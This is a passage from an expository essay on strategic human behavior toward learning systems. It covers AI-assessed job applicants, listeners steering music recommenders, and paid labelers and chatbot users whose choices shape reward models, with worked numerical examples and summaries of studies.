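where ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes, γ how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the error can change. The proof requires an error that changes smoothly, so it does not cover an all-or-nothing bar like the lender's. When any of the conditions fails, retraining may go around in circles. Imagine an app that predicts whether a road will be jammed, used by every driver in town. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear, so the app learns to predict a clear road, and the next day everyone takes it.

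The lender's threshold settled at 0.63 while still wrongly accepting an eighth of all applicants, and retraining on any later batch of data would have produced the same threshold. A developer who retrains a system until it stops changing might therefore wrongly conclude that it has learned what people want.

### Gaming and real improvement

The applicants described so far changed their scores without changing their abilities. A student can do this by cheating on an exam, but can also raise the score by studying and learning more. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models both options. Cheating, for example by hiring an impostor, changes only the score, and the institution catches it with some probability. Studying can improve the student's ability, but it may fail. Students choose between the two without knowing what score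 either will bring.

In this model, an institution that raises its bar to protect itself from cheating may cause more of it. The share of unqualified students who cheat rises steadily with the bar if the chance of catching a cheat and the chance that studying succeeds add up to at least 1. Otherwise, it first rises and then falls. The institution could do better by catching more cheats or reducing the effort that studying takes. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), earlier work found that an institution can encourage improvement only if some way of improving gives a better return on effort than every way of gaming.

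Improvement is harder to define for preferences. An applicant who takes a statistics course only to look analytical may come to like statistics. Another may take the same course and hate it, yet list it on the application in the same way. A learner that discounted the course as gaming would be right about the second applicant and wrong about the first. The bargaining players who kept rejecting low offers after their training ended presented the same difficulty.

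### Guessing at the rule

All of these models assume that applicants know the rule, or at least understand their chances under it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested whether people understand a rule that they can see. Participants saw how much weight an algorithm gave to each feature and had a budget to spend on raising their scores. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. They did worse when there were more features or the weights were more unequal.

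Suppose a rule gives 80 percent of the weight to a test and 20 percent to an essay, and an applicant thinks the split is 60 to 40. Ten extra points on the essay add 2 points to the total instead of the expected 4, and the applicant falls short. Others who misjudge the weights do more than they need to, or give up when they could have succeeded. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can also hurt the institution, if qualified applicants fall short while unqualified ones overshoot.

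The mistakes also make gaming harder to detect. In the worked example, many people score exactly 0.75, so any analyst would see that something was wrong. If applicants misjudge the rule in different ways, their scores spread out and may look like natural variation.

Most job applicants see no rule and may know only that an AI will judge them. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human assessor. They call this the AI assessment effect and attribute it to a common belief that AI prioritizes analytical traits.

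In one of these experiments, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Those with an AI assessor gave analytical statements higher ratings on average than those with a human assessor (6.00 versus 5.59) and intuitive statements lower ones (4.20 versus 4.82). Participants also thought the AI would emphasize analytical traits much more than the human would (5.79 versus 4.19).

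Eight of the twelve studies appear in the main article:

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Effect of AI compared with human assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | Self-rating in a job application | d = 0.25 |
| 1 | 513 | Self-reported approach to a task | d = 0.44 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Self-reported approach to a task | d = 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,138 | Self-reported approach to a task | d = 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,789 | Ranking of own traits | r = 0.11 |
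| 5a | 2,321 | Ranking of own traits | r = 0.10 |
| 5b | 2,370 | Ranking of own traits | r = 0.06 |
| 6 | 2,330 | Ranking of own traits | r = 0.15 |

Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2. All the effects are small to moderate, but they are in the same direction. The pilot used freelancers applying for a real job on the platform Upwork, although Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment there.

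The pilot and Studies 1 to 3 relied on self-reports. In the later studies, people ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and their ranking helped determine whether they could join a paid research pool. Goergen and colleagues count this ranking as behavior because it forced a choice and had consequences. But participants were still describing themselves, and nobody observed whether they went on to think or work more analytically.

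Study 3 included a baseline condition, in which people described themselves without any mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people with a human assessor and 5.85 for people with an AI assessor. Relative to no assessment, the effect was d = 0.45 for the AI and d = 0.19 for the human. An employer that treated answers to a human assessor as the truth would subtract 0.25 points from the AI answers and leave 0.18 points of distortion. The baseline has limits too, because these participants knew that researchers would read their answers, and people may flatter themselves even in private.

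The same people returned at least four days later, and some then had a different kind of assessor. An employer who hired everyone with an average above 6 would have hired 27 percent of participants only when they had the AI assessor. Part of that 27 percent is probably due to ordinary inconsistency, because people seldom answer a questionnaire the same way twice.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

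Changing a self-description takes less effort than producing better work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. The same criteria applied to everyone's captions, which should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a dollar.

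Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions than workers with a human judge (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). They also pasted in text for 20 percent of their captions, compared with 10 percent in the other group, which suggests that more of them used outside help such as a chatbot.

Almog and colleagues then had both ChatGPT and human graders mark all the captions out of 9:

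| Graded by | Written for ChatGPT | Written for a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 | −0.27 |
| Human graders | 5.07 | 4.97 | +0.10 |

Whether quality fell therefore depends on who graded the captions and whether length is taken into account. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it, while human graders slightly preferred them. But both graded longer captions higher. Each additional 100 characters added about half a point to ChatGPT's grades and a full point to the human grades, so the extra 22 characters in captions written for ChatGPT should have added about 0.11 and 0.22 points. At equal length, those captions were worse by roughly 0.38 points according to ChatGPT and 0.12 according to the human graders. Almog and colleagues report declines of 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the instructions.

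An employer who cares about the finished caption might not mind, since human readers judged the longer captions to be at least as good. The comparison at equal length also has a weakness. The judge influenced caption length, so a 250-character caption written for a human may come from a more diligent worker than one written for ChatGPT. The evidence that people wrote more for the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they wrote less carefully.

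Almog and colleagues suggest that people with a human judge kept their captions short because they expected a human to prefer concise writing. If so, they were mistaken, since the human graders rewarded length twice as much as ChatGPT did, and people can be wrong about human judges as well as AI ones. Pride may also have been a factor. Workers with a human judge rated how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for workers with an AI judge.

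Every worker in this experiment wrote for a judge, so neither set of captions shows how people would write without one. Employers are unlikely to collect unjudged writing, and they have a strong reason to prefer the AI judge, since grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with graduate students.

### Changing what applicants believe

If people adapt to what they think an AI rewards, changing that belief should change their behavior. Goergen and colleagues tested this twice. In Study 5a, some participants wrote down reasons their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked their analytical traits about as high as people assessed by a human did, so the AI assessment effect disappeared.

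Study 5b reversed the effect. Some participants read that it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and wrote down a reason why it might be able to. They described themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor did. The ranks of the four analytical traits in this task add up to between 10 and 26, and a higher total means a less analytical self-description. The median total was 19 with an ordinary AI assessor, 20 with a human assessor and 21 after the writing exercise.

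The reversal was small (r = 0.06), and the text practically told participants which traits to emphasize. Many people also quit when they reached the writing task. In Study 5b, 144 dropped out of the group with that task, compared with 31 and 34 in the others, so those who remained may have been unusually cooperative. The two studies are still better evidence for the role of beliefs than the questionnaires, because the researchers directly changed what participants believed.

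Because the effect can reverse, a fixed adjustment cannot reliably correct applicants' answers. A developer who had measured the usual effect could subtract 0.43 points from every analytical self-rating given to an AI, but this would increase the error for applicants who had just read that modern systems are good at recognizing emotions. The same software could distort answers in opposite directions in different years, or in different groups of applicants, depending on what people had heard about it.

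Secrecy does not solve the problem, because people who know nothing about a rule still act on their guesses. Employers may not be able to keep the use of AI secret, since laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require some of them to disclose it. Adding a human helps a little. In Study 6, when participants learned that an AI would make the first assessment and a human the final decision, their self-descriptions fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone. Publishing the whole rule would correct some mistaken beliefs but also help people game it accurately, as in Kenya.

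A developer could instead ask applicants what they think the system rewards and adjust each person's answers accordingly. In Study 1, differences in this belief accounted statistically for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in analytical self-descriptions. But applicants who say they think the system rewards analytical people also reveal that they know which trait to fake. They would have little reason to answer honestly unless someone with no say in the decision asked the question and they believed the employer would never see the answer.

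## Music listeners who try to steer their recommendations

Job applicants want a favorable decision even if it is the wrong one, but music listeners mostly want an app to infer their taste correctly, since it will then play songs they enjoy. Even so, an app may learn from their behavior so crudely that they get better songs by misleading it than by behaving naturally.

### Naive and strategic listeners

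A naive user responds to each recommendation Z in whatever way B brings the most enjoyment now, and so maximizes U(Z, B). A strategic user knows that each response affects later recommendations, and maximizes the expected total over all T of them:

U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Suppose a listener likes polka but prefers jazz. Playing a polka is worth 1, playing a jazz song is worth 2, and skipping is worth 0. The app starts with a polka and uses the listener's response to choose the next ten songs. If the listener plays the polka, the app will choose eight polkas and two jazz songs. If the listener skips it, the app will choose two polkas and eight jazz songs.

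- Playing it brings 1 + (8 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 13.
- Skipping it brings 0 + (2 × 1) + (8 × 2) = 18.

The naive listener plays the polka, and the strategic listener skips it, giving up 1 now to gain 6 later. In the additive model, u is +1 and the observer's term is −6. An app that took the skip at face value would infer that the listener disliked polka and leave it out of a party playlist. Unlike the person with the paperclips, who taught the robot something accurate, this listener teaches the app something false because it cannot represent liking polka "now and then".

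The best choice depends on how many songs will follow. If there were only one more, with the same proportions serving as probabilities, playing the polka would be better (2.2 on average, compared with 1.8). A naive listener would play it regardless of how many songs followed or how the app learned. Researchers can therefore test for strategic behavior by changing what people believe about either of these.

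### The music player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player for this purpose. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Whatever the listener did, the player drew songs at random from a bank of 196 hits, so the groups differed only in what the researchers had told them.

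At the start, half the participants learned that an algorithm would analyze their behavior and recommend music to them at the end. The other half learned only that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, each participant also received one of three messages at random. One said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another said that it would give more weight to listening time. The third just asked participants to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

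People who were told that likes and dislikes counted most used them for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who were told that listening time counted most. Cen and colleagues give the ratio as 1.9 in their summary, though these averages give 1.8. The group that was told nothing about the method fell about halfway between. The message about listening time had no clear effect on how long people listened on average. There was weak evidence that their listening times varied more, which would happen if people played their favorites for longer and cut other songs short.

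Expecting personal recommendations also changed behavior. Participants who expected them used 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have sorted through the music to train the algorithm rather than listening for enjoyment.

A learner that ignored the messages would conclude that people in the "likes" group had stronger opinions about music than people in the "listening time" group. The experiment does not show whether the learner would also overrate or underrate the songs, because the main measure adds likes and dislikes together.

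Cen and colleagues did not find that the message about likes had a larger effect on participants who expected recommendations. This fits the strategic model poorly, because if people press buttons to improve their own recommendations, the message should matter most to those who expect some. They suggest that participants already believed from using other apps that likes matter most, whatever the message said. Perhaps even participants who expected no recommendations wanted the study to record their taste correctly, much as the bargaining players trained an AI that only others would encounter.

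Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains the results:

- The promise of recommendations did not reveal which behavior the researchers were tracking, yet it raised even clicks on the pause and back buttons, which no message mentioned.
- People who heard about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes, although their message did not mention these.
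- Younger and older participants responded to the promise in different ways. Those under 35 mainly skipped faster, while older people clicked more.

The evidence from the promise is the most convincing. The other results could reflect a wish to be helpful, since an obliging participant might well stop pressing "like" after hearing that listening time mattered, and people of different ages may have different ideas of how to help. The promise also increased likes and dislikes more among frequent users of music apps (by 4.7, compared with 1.5 among others), which supports the strategic explanation because frequent users presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

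In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described steering algorithms in daily life, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the question gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to report it, and because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions with widely varying results. But some answers are hard to interpret as anything other than steering. One participant had pressed "like" during the experiment to get more punk music: "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Another played things they disliked and left the room, so that YouTube would not pigeonhole them.

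### When the algorithm changes

Steering can help a platform as long as its algorithm stays the same. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show this in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* with a film service that recognizes only horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. Someone who enjoys mostly horror and a few comedies may do better to ignore the comedies, so that the service classifies them as a horror fan. It then shows them more films they like and gets more clicks.

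The trouble starts when the service changes its rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user likes 60 of 100 horror films and 40 of 100 comedies. The service then drops 50 gory horror films, all of which the user liked, and 50 crude comedies, none of which they liked. The user can choose what to click, and the service fills the feed accordingly:

| What the user clicks on | Films they like in the feed, old rule | Films they like in the feed, new rule |
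|---|---|---|
| Everything they like | 50% | 50% |
| Only the horror they like | 60% | 20% |
| Only the comedies they like | 40% | 80% |

Under the old rule, a strategic user clicks only on horror, so the service has no record of them liking a comedy. The service predicts that the new rule will cut their clicks from 60 percent of recommendations to 20 percent. But under the new rule, the user switches to comedies and clicks on 80 percent. Even if the service predicted clicks perfectly under the old rule, it could still reject a change that would benefit everyone.

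Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove a more general version. The prediction can be about as wrong as possible even when the two algorithms are almost identical and the service can model nearly any behavior. If users were naive, the same service could make its prediction arbitrarily accurate. The proof shows that some users would cause such an error, not that typical users do, and it assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works. Real users have to guess, so they may react to a change slowly or not at all.

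A better model of users can leave both the app and the listener worse off. In the polka example, the app might learn to recognize people who skip songs they like. The listener would then have to go further to disguise their tastes, such as by skipping some of the jazz as well.

### Listeners with minority tastes

Users with unusual tastes have more reason to steer. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model a service that shows new users a mixture of content during a trial period and then settles on one kind for each user. In their main example, a majority and a minority each have their own favorite content, and both groups also like mainstream content.

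In a musical version, minority listeners like 90 percent of mainstream songs and 90 percent of the songs in their own niche. The trial is short, so some of them happen to play mainstream songs but none from the niche, and the service classifies them as majority listeners. The service has an 81 percent chance of recognizing minority listeners' taste if they play whatever they like, and always recognizes it if they avoid mainstream songs. Avoiding these songs reduces their enjoyment during the trial by 0.30, but the higher chance of good recommendations is worth about 0.35. They therefore skip every mainstream song, while majority listeners play whatever they like.

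Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will consume everything in their niche, including items they dislike. The example supports this less clearly, because the service already recognizes anyone who avoids all other content. But one person in a survey of 100 American TikTok users described doing this, carefully watching videos in the "correct" categories to the end even without being interested in them.

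A learner that took this behavior at face value would infer that the two groups had nothing in common. This is the reverse of pooling, since people with overlapping tastes behave as if their tastes were entirely different. The exaggeration also hurts the minority. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each minority member would do at least as well if the other members stopped exaggerating. Their exaggeration gives the service a stereotyped picture of the minority, so the service may fail to recognize members who behave more naturally.

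However, honest ratings do not always help a minority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyzes a system that explores too little to learn unusual tastes. When everyone rates honestly, majority users get what they like, and minority users get popular items they don't like. If majority users deliberately give high ratings to minority items, recommendations can improve for the minority without getting worse for anyone else, even though those ratings misstate what the majority enjoys.

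### Evidence from real platforms

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Many deliberately used clicks and skips as signals, and some quickly skipped videos they normally enjoyed to get more variety. Interviews can show why people do this but not how much of a platform's data it affects. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect strategic behavior more from content suppliers than from users. This is plausible, since a creator's income may depend on the algorithm, but users could still distort the data considerably if many steer a little.

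A randomized experiment on a large short-video platform shows how data from one period can shape the next, even when users are not trying to steer their recommendations. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. The platform made these videos more likely to appear for some users between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

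Luo and colleagues argue that the algorithm had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the algorithm then recommended more such videos. Luo and colleagues call this a correction because it matched users with content they wanted to watch. But people who watch a celebrity at 3 a.m. may also want to be asleep, and the algorithm learned only that they wanted to watch. The experiment shows that changing what people see can change an algorithm's recommendations for weeks, but it did not test whether people alter their behavior to control the algorithm.

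### Disclosure, controls and random variation

If a platform told users what it tracks, they would at least have a shared understanding of what a "like" means, and fewer people would press it for reasons the platform didn't expect. But the music experiment shows that disclosure also changes how people behave. Some platforms look for a signal that people don't think to control, such as how long they pause over a post. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry warn that users who find out will start to control that signal too, leading to a cat-and-mouse game, and will trust the platform less.

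Direct controls address the reason for steering. If the listener in the polka example could ask for two polkas in every ten songs, they could play the first one instead of skipping it and still get the mixture they wanted, raising their total from 18 to 19. The app would learn both that they liked polka and how often they wanted to hear it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend this kind of feedback tool, along with a choice of algorithms for different moods.

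The Blink-182 fan's "like" can mean "I enjoyed this" or "play me more of this kind". Haupt and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that a platform can use explicit feedback, including likes, without accounting for strategic behavior. A button that asked only about future songs would be clearer, but it would not reveal whether the fan had enjoyed the current song.

Users must also believe that a control works and find it useful for their purpose. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app, cites users who said the app's "Not Interested" button failed to stop unwanted videos, and adds that even a measurable effect may be smaller than users expect. Li, Kuo and colleagues' interviewees used explicit controls mainly to remove inappropriate content and make recommendations more relevant. They relied more on deliberate clicks and skips to get variety,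 so a "Not Interested" button would leave much of that steering in the data.

A music service could remove the incentive to steer completely by playing the same mainstream songs to everyone. Such a service would be strategyproof, meaning that nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences. Its listeners would play whatever they liked, but the service could not use what it learned to personalize their music. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry therefore call an algorithm trustworthy only if users have no reason to steer it and get at least a certain benefit from behaving naturally.

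A platform could also estimate the distortion by randomly varying what it tells people, as Cen and colleagues did. This would show how much behavior depends on the stated rule, but not how people would behave if nothing were learning from them. The 5.3-song gap between the two messages can't be compared with undistorted behavior, because even the people who heard neither message may have followed habits from Spotify. An average also hides people who react in opposite ways, so it can't be used to correct an individual's profile. A platform that announced false rules would risk losing the trust its other corrections depend on. If it announced true rules and varied the algorithm to match, people would receive different songs, and the platform could not separate their reaction to the rule from their reaction to the music. Playing random songs for a while would solve this problem but make the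 music worse.

A private mode would give a better baseline. In the TikTok survey, nearly 30 percent of users said they would watch more kinds of content if the app did not record it. About a third of these wanted to see things they would be embarrassed to be associated with, and the rest wanted to explore or to avoid clogging their feeds. But the platform cannot learn from private sessions without breaking its promise not to record them, and that promise is what makes the sessions informative. Haupt and colleagues suggest a narrower promise, to ignore only what people do with mainstream content. Minority users could then enjoy mainstream content freely during the trial, but the service would have less information for telling the groups apart.

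## Paid labelers and chatbot users as sources of training data

Many of the people whose choices train language models earn their living by choosing between answers, so they are less free to leave than music listeners, who can close an app that recommends the wrong songs.

Developers pay workers, called labelers or annotators, to compare a language model's answers. If several people judge the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority, before fitting a scoring function called a reward model (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Some newer methods train on the rankings directly, without a reward model.

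Users supply comparisons too. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), companies collecting data for a new reward model ask users to choose between two answers.

Labelers and chatbot users face different kinds of power. Labelers have reason to worry about the answers they give, because a client can reject their work and a platform can close their account. A chatbot company has little reason to punish a user for a question, but it keeps a record that a court, the police or an advertiser might see, so users have reason to worry about what they ask.

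### Labelers who give the expected answer

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three labeling platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina between 2019 and 2021. They analyzed 210 instruction documents and interviewed workers, managers and clients. The Venezuelan workers earned about 20 dollars a week on average. Miceli and Posada put the national minimum wage at the time at about one dollar a month. One worker with diabetes, who had to pay for her own insulin, said the platform was her only income.

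These workers could lose that income without warning. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and workers banned before that point lost the money. One man never learned why his account stopped working. He said that anyone who asked in the company's chat channel risked a ban. In the additive model, k is very large here.

The platforms' software checked workers in three ways. It repeated items and penalized workers who changed their answers. It tested them on items that looked like ordinary work but had an answer key. It also compared each worker's answers with other workers' answers and treated the most common one as correct. Workers responded by writing guides for each other in Spanish, which translated the English instructions and helped people stay close to the majority.

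Suppose six of ten labelers privately prefer answer B, but all ten have read in a guide that the software accepts A, so they all choose A. The developer sees perfect agreement, which usually counts as a sign of good data, and the reward model learns to score A higher even though most of the labelers prefer B.

Hidden test questions help when there is a right answer. In an experiment reported in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people each compared nine pairs of answers. Two of the nine were test questions, and people earned a bonus for getting both right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven, but those seven also had fairly clear right answers. When the question is whether a joke is offensive, the same test removes people whose sense of humor differs from the client's.

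Gonzalo, one of the Venezuelan platform workers, told Miceli and Posada about a task in which he had to find hateful posts. He had concluded that the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful. As a Latino, he thought it was hateful, but he expected the client to mark that answer wrong. A system trained on his labels would learn that Latin American readers don't mind the sentence.

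*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and reached a similar conclusion, that workers in precarious jobs put compliance ahead of their honest judgment to avoid losing money. Posada is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent, although the review draws on a much wider literature. The fieldwork in Venezuela and Argentina mostly concerned images and content moderation. The task closest to comparing chatbot answers was choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions. The interviews are also much better evidence that workers felt pressure than of how many labels the pressure changed. Measuring that would require a baseline, such as a random share of tasks that workers knew nobody would score.

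### When following the client is the job

A labeler can give the client's answer without hiding anything. One platform that trained workers to label street scenes for self-driving cars told them to think like a machine. If the instructions say that an ambulance is not a "car", it doesn't matter whether the worker thinks it is one. Workers' own views can also be irrelevant when they label data for chatbots.

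Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might.

Two projects from 2022 illustrate the difference. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, was "aligning to our preferences", meaning their own. They chose labelers partly for agreeing with them, with 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff. A labeler who suppressed a personal opinion to give OpenAI's answer was doing the job correctly. Anthropic's researchers let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement. A worker there who tried to guess Anthropic's opinion would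 have hidden the judgment the company was paying for.

Workers often can't tell whether they are supposed to give their own views or apply the company's. One document that Miceli and Posada collected began, "We value your individual opinion", and ended with a warning that people who gave low-quality responses would lose their access and their pay. Coyne finds a milder version of the problem in OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI asked labelers to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't make clear whose idea of harm they should apply, so some will follow company policy and others their own views.

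Labels that mix company policy with labelers' own preferences may represent neither. Suppose company policy favors answer A, but only 30 percent of labelers prefer it. If half of the labelers follow the policy and half follow their own preferences, 65 percent of the labels will favor A. Under the logit rule, these labels imply an advantage for A of about 0.6, whereas the labelers' own preferences imply a disadvantage of about 0.8. The company would not learn how strongly its policy favors A or that most labelers prefer B.

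Coyne recommends splitting such tasks into parts and deciding the labeler's role in each. A developer could first ask which answer the written policy favors, and then which one the labeler would choose. It could score the first reply against an answer key and pay for the second regardless of which answer the labeler chose. This would work only if labelers believed that the second reply could not count against them, and those who have seen colleagues banned without explanation would have reason to doubt it.

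Even without fear, a label may fail to show a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labelers have no settled opinion on the questions they answer, much as Yudin argues about Russians and Putin. When they removed the least consistent labelers from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of labelers therefore matters a great deal, though these figures don't establish that the remaining labelers were right.

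A consistency test can catch people who answer at random, but it will pass a frightened worker who applies the client's rule every time. The Venezuelan platforms punished inconsistency, so their workers had a reason to follow one rule consistently.

Labels can also change because people reconsider them. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of short texts and then explain how their own background affected the rating. One woman called a job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. Nothing suggests that she had been afraid. Another participant was uneasy about sharing personal details until she heard that the recruitment platform would not pass them on, which looks more like an observer effect. A developer who saw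 only the first ratings could not tell which were hasty and which were guarded.

When labelers make mistakes independently, the mistakes cancel out as more labelers are added. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions push many labelers in the same direction, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model. This is still a hypothesis, but a shared fear of having work rejected would have that effect, and hiring more people on the same terms would not reduce it.

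### Labelers who want to steer the model

Some labelers may care less about pleasing the client than about how the finished model behaves, and may exaggerate their preferences to influence it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this problem with k labelers who each compare n pairs of answers. A labeler's preferences are a set of weights on known features of an answer, such as its length or warmth. Labelers can choose according to their real weights or as someone with different weights would.

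An algorithm turns all the comparisons into a policy, which determines what answers the model gives. The algorithm is strategyproof if, for every labeler and whatever the other labelers do,

expected value to the labeler of the policy after honest answers ≥ expected value to the labeler of the policy after any other answers

Standard methods do not satisfy this condition. Suppose one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, a method that maximizes average value picks A, which averages 0.5, over B, which averages 0.375. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. A then appears worthless to them, so its average falls to 0.25 and the method picks B. This pretense raises the first labeler's real value from 0.5 to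 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single labeler can sometimes destroy nearly all of the value the group could have had by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Preventing manipulation can also reduce the average value achieved. They prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average. The proof treats labelers as voters and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes and that nobody can manipulate must always follow the same voter. A version for rules that involve chance also allows votes between two fixed options, but this does not improve the bound.

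To see where the fraction comes from, imagine three labelers and a rule that always follows the first. The first labeler's favorite answer is worth 1 to them and 0 to the others. Another answer is worth 0.99 to the first labeler and 1 to the others. The rule picks the favorite, which has an average value of one third, although the other answer averages almost 1. With 100 labelers, the same rule could achieve as little as a hundredth of the best average. A group with similar tastes would lose far less, but the developer doesn't know in advance how similar the labelers' tastes are.

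The bound applies when labelers may have any preferences at all. It can be avoided when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose that a developer must decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, and that three labelers have ideal points of 0, 0.4 and 1. Each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If the developer averages honest reports, the setting is 0.47. The third labeler can do better by reporting 2.6:

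(0 + 0.4 + 2.6) / 3 = 1

This is exactly what the third labeler wants. In practice, labelers don't type a number, but one can get a similar effect by always choosing the more cautious answer, even when it is more cautious than they would like.

The median of the three honest reports is 0.4, and no labeler can gain by misreporting. The median stays at 0.4 whether the third labeler reports 1, 2.6 or 100. That labeler can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which would make the result worse for them. The first labeler can move it only upward, away from 0, and the middle labeler already has the setting they want.

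Keeping the average but forbidding reports outside the range from 0 to 1 would stop the third labeler, but the middle one could then report 0.2, which would lower the average from 0.47 to exactly 0.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to many features. Their method estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This might not be possible for a chatbot, since more cautious answers are usually also longer.

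Because the weights are estimates, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most that a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features, provided that the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The shortfall in average value has two parts, which shrink or grow roughly like

√(d/k) and k·√(d/n)

More labelers reduce the first part but increase the second, so a developer who doubles the number of labelers must ask each for four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. The first part also depends on the assumption that the median and the average converge in a large group. If 60 percent of people slightly dislike a feature that the other 40 percent badly need, the median will go against the minority however many people take part.

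None of this helps a labeler who is afraid of an employer, because the definition above assumes that labelers care only about the finished model. It leaves out a worker's fear of losing an account over a wrong answer. Suppose the middle labeler believes the client wants a setting of 1, and reports 1 to be safe. The reports change from 0, 0.4 and 1 to 0, 1 and 1, which raises the median from 0.4 to 1 but the average only from 0.47 to 0.67. The median resists exaggeration by one person, but it can amplify pressure that moves people in the middle. To remedy the fear, the employer has to change what it does with the answers.

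### What users tell chatbots and what they leave out

Chatbot users seldom depend on the company for money, but their questions can reveal far more than a labeler's ratings do. After the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, many US states banned abortion, and a question about ending a pregnancy could become evidence. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All were registered female at birth, and half lived in states that banned abortion.

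Eleven of the 18 people had given a chatbot personal information, such as their age, menstrual cycle dates or symptoms that worried them. One had described her bleeding during an abortion at home, in a state where this was legal, and asked when she should be concerned. Fifteen had deliberately withheld something, so at least eight had done both.

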